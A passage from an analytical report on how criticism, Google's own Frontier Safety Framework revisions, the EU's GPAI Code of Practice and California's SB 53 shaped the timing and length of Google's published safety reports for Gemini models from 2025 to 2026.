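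Stanford's transparency index scores companies on specific questions about openness. Google had scored zero on the one about how it acquires its data, and the Flash cards are unlikely to have raised that score, since they add nothing to the November 2025 description of the data. A rater would also have to decide whether to judge Google on its best document of the year or on the ones that accompanied most of its releases. Most releases from December 2025 to early September 2026 came with short cards, and most of those cards based their frontier safety verdicts on tests of another model.

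## Did criticism, law or Google's own plans change its practice?

The order of events suggests that criticism or Google's own plans led it to publish sooner, and that European law shaped what it wrote. None of the three fully explains why Google wrote long frontier safety reports for some models and a short table or nothing for others.

### The spring and summer of 2025

Google added frontier safety results to the Gemini 2.5 Pro card on 28 April 2025, 11 days after *Fortune* reported experts' complaints about the first version. But Google had already promised in that first version that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon", and on 2 April its spokesperson had called more safety information "forthcoming". Eleven days is also little time for work that included having experts assess the model's answers about weapons, so Google probably had most of the results before the complaints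 appeared.

Criticism may still have sped up publication. Transformer criticized the launch in its first week, before Google made its "forthcoming" statement in reply to a reporter. Google had also taken about four months to publish dangerous-capability results the last time, compared with 34 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Google first published full frontier results on launch day with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, on 1 August 2025. The parliamentarians' open letter came four weeks later, so it can't have caused this change. The EU's rules for such models took effect the day after the launch, so Google had no legal duty yet to publish the results. It may have been preparing for those rules, but in May, before the EU had finalised its code, it had already said it would take extra time over Deep Think's safety tests.

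### What became of the letter's three demands

In the letter of 29 August 2025, PauseAI UK and its signatories asked Google to define deployment, to publish a timeline for its safety reports, and to name each model's outside testers and give the dates of their tests.

Google has largely met the demand on deployment. Version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework required a review of dangerous models only before general availability. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), published 24 days after the letter, requires the review before any "external deployment". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) defines that term as a release to anyone outside Google. Google may skip the full assessment for small, private releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if an internal body accepts the risk, but the March 2025 launch could not have qualified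 for this exemption.

The letter may not have caused the change, because Google had probably drafted much of version 3.0 before receiving it. The new definition also determines only when Google must test and review a model, not when it must publish the results.

Google has not met the demand for a publication timeline. Since late 2025 it has published most model cards on launch day, but it has not promised to keep doing so. When its frontier report on Gemini 3.7 Flash was late, it said only that the report would come "shortly".

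Google has partly met the letter's demand for information about outside testers with every model. It named the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and three companies as testers of Gemini 3 Pro, but gave no dates, and it mentioned no outside testers in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card.

Criticism explains UK AISI's early access to Gemini 3 Pro better than it explains Google's other changes. The access came less than three months after Google had to admit that it gave the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after release, and neither EU nor Californian law requires Google to give a British body access. But Google had reportedly given the institute earlier Gemini models, so it may just have returned to its earlier practice.

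### What Google's framework promises

The three versions of Google's framework that cover this period contain many changes, but almost none to the rules on disclosure. If Google had planned all along to publish more, the plan should appear there.

| | Version 2.0, February 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2025 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to publish test results | None | None | None |
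| Telling governments | Google "aims" to, if a model reaches a critical capability level (CCL) and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety | Same | Same |
| Testing a new frontier model | "Regularly" | For its first release outside Google | Before its first release outside Google, with an exception for small, private releases |
| Retesting a later version | After an exceptional jump in ability | After any material gain | After a material gain that could also undermine the case for the model's safety |

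The clause on governments changed by only a few words between versions 2.0 and 3.0. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote in version 2.0 that it would share information where this helped "the development of safe AI", and in later versions the phrase is "safety of frontier AI". The clause has probably never applied, because Google has not announced that any Gemini model reached a CCL. UK AISI's access to Gemini 3 Pro did not depend on the clause.

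The framework therefore doesn't explain why Google published more, though it helps explain how Google could publish on time, since a company that tests a model before releasing it has results ready on launch day. Version 3.1 also helps explain the thin cards of mid-2026. Version 3.0 required a new assessment after any material gain in ability, while version 3.1 requires one only if Google also believes that the gain could undermine its earlier safety argument. A month after version 3.1, Google began clearing Flash models for most domains by citing tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

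Google's staff have said little about their motives. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, attribute version 3.0 of the framework to work with outside experts, "lessons learned from implementing previous versions" and evolving best practice. They mention neither the late card nor any law. Google opens the Gemini 3 Pro report by describing its framework and does not explain there why it moved the results from the model card to a separate document. These omissions are weak evidence either way, since companies seldom credit their critics or say that a law made them act.

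### What the EU requires, and how much the public sees

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most advanced ones. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, and Google signed it. The experts who led the drafting of the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* named Gemini 2.5 Pro as an example of a model that the duties cover.

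Signatories must write a Model Report on each such model before putting it on the EU market. It must include:

- a detailed justification for judging the risks acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail;
- all test results relevant to those risks, with the scoring method, the effort put into getting the model's best performance, and comparisons with people where they apply;
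- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- any available reports by independent evaluators and the reasons for choosing them, or a justification for not using any.

Google left some of these items out of its public report on Gemini 3 Pro, including what evidence would overturn its conclusions about weapons.

Google must send the Model Report by launch to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and may remove only what national security law requires. The office may accept a delay of up to 15 business days from a developer acting in good faith, provided the developer immediately sends an interim report justifying the release. The frontier results for Gemini 2.5 Pro came 24 weekdays after launch, a delay that would have exceeded even this extension.

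The public is entitled to much less than the AI Office. The code's commitment on publication requires a signatory to publish a summary of its Model Report, but only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, and the signatory may leave out anything whose publication would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Office may therefore hold a far more detailed account of Gemini 3 Pro than the 25 pages Google published, and of Gemini 3.1 Pro than its two-page table.

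A signatory must normally tell the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, but this rule doesn't require a public notice either. Google's cards omit the May 2026 test in which a Gemini model entered three companies' systems. If that counted as a serious breach, Google should have reported it to the office, but not necessarily to the public.

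### Signs of the EU code in Google's documents

There is good evidence that the code influenced Google's writing. Under the code, a company must reassess its framework early if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the framework's adequacy, or the company's adherence to it, has been "materially undermined". Google used both phrases for the same purpose in version 3.0 of its framework. In the same passage, it used the EU's term "systemic risk", although it otherwise writes of "severe" risk. It replaced "systemic risk" in version 3.1.

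The Gemini 3 Pro report has other parallels with the code. Google says it considered whether outside tests had exposed any deficiencies in its "systemic risk assessment and mitigation processes". It justifies its choice of testers by their expertise and experience, as the code requires. It also says it allows for a "safety margin" to cover the limits of its tests, which the code also requires. Google most likely consulted the code when writing the report.

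The code also requires every signatory to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. Google added harmful manipulation to its framework ten weeks after the Commission published the final code. Flynn and colleagues say the addition builds on Google's own research into manipulation, and that may well be true too.

The companies also influenced the EU. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft of the code with leading AI companies' existing practices, and collected passages from the companies' public documents that matched its measures. Some of the shared language may come from sources that both the companies and the EU drew on. The timing of the companies' revisions is at best weak evidence that the code influenced them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025),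 Meta, xAI and Google all issued or revised frameworks between 14 July and 22 September 2025, just after the final code came out, but OpenAI and Anthropic had revised theirs in April and May.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 goes further on publication, requiring a developer to publish a transparency report on its website before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the report summarises the model's abilities, intended uses, risk-assessment results, outside evaluations and safeguards. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) reports that the governor signed the law on 29 September 2025 and that the state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties for breaches. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

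The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) contains the definition of deployment that the British parliamentarians wanted from Google. Under the law, deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. That exception would be hard to apply to an "experimental" model that hundreds of millions of people could use for everyday work, though Google might have argued that the release qualified because it collected feedback.

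Gemini 4 Argon is a closer case. Google gave the model to selected cyber defenders from 30 September 2026, and its index dates the model card 13 October. If the defenders were using Argon for real work, and not mainly to evaluate it, the law would seem to require a transparency report by 30 September. The index shows only the latest edition of a card, so Google may have published a report by then. The law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and Google doesn't publish how many it used to train Gemini.

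SB 53 can't explain the length of Google's reports. A developer may put the required summaries in its model card, and a two-page table like the one for Gemini 3.1 Pro may well be enough to comply. Google published 25 pages on Gemini 3 Pro six weeks before the law took effect, and two pages on its successor seven weeks after it did.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Hochul described it as building on California's law. By her account, developers must report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will assess large developers and publish an annual report. These reports could make more information public than either existing law does, depending on how much the office puts in them.

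### Which duties applied to each release

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the EU duties apply to new models from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

| Release | EU duties | California's SB 53 | Frontier results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March 2025 | Not yet in force | Not yet law | In the card, 34 days later |
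| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, 1 August 2025 | Began the next day | Not yet law | In the card, same day |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | In force, not enforceable | Signed, not in force | 25-page report, same day |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February 2026 | In force, not enforceable | In force | Two-page table, same day |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, 13 August 2026 | Enforceable | In force | Summary same day, report within three weeks |
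| Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September 2026 | Enforceable | In force | 217-page report, October |

Google resumed writing separate reports 11 days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, with its first model release since then. This fits the legal explanation well, but worrying test results could also have led Google to write more. Gemini 3.7 Flash had set off alerts for both weapons and cyberattacks, and Argon was capable enough at security work that Google restricted its release. Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't fit this second explanation, because it crossed the cyber alert threshold, as Gemini 3 Pro had, and got two pages.

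No regulator appears to have publicly accused Google of breaking either law. The accusations against it have come from journalists, campaigners and parliamentarians, and they concern its voluntary commitments. The lack of accusations from regulators is only mild evidence that Google has complied with the laws, because the EU could not penalise anyone until August 2026 and much of what Google must tell the AI Office is confidential.

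### What evidence would separate the causes

The most useful evidence would be the dates when Google ran its frontier tests on the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. If Google had the results at launch, it chose to hold them back, and it is more likely that criticism changed its mind. If it ran the tests in April, the delay was mostly due to the time needed to do the work, and the critics probably affected little more than the wording. For the later reports, someone could compare the Gemini 3 Pro Model Report held by the AI Office with the public version. If the public version is an edited copy, the EU code explains most of its contents.

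Comparing Google with its rivals is a rougher test of the law's effect. OpenAI and Anthropic face the same laws but did not have the same scandal over a missing card, and both published long safety reports before the laws applied. If law were the main cause, Google's reports should have moved closer to theirs after August 2025 and stayed there. Instead, they moved closer in November, fell back for nine months and then became longer than at least one of Anthropic's.

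The evidence is three long reports from one company in less than a year, so almost any explanation can be made to fit. The causes also influence one another. Kevin Bankston used the late card to argue that lawmakers should require transparency. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, according to the Legislature's analysis of SB 53, so Google's own plans now have legal force there. But Google still writes the framework, and when it narrowed the conditions for retesting in April 2026, it listed the change as "Included more detail on our risk management process".
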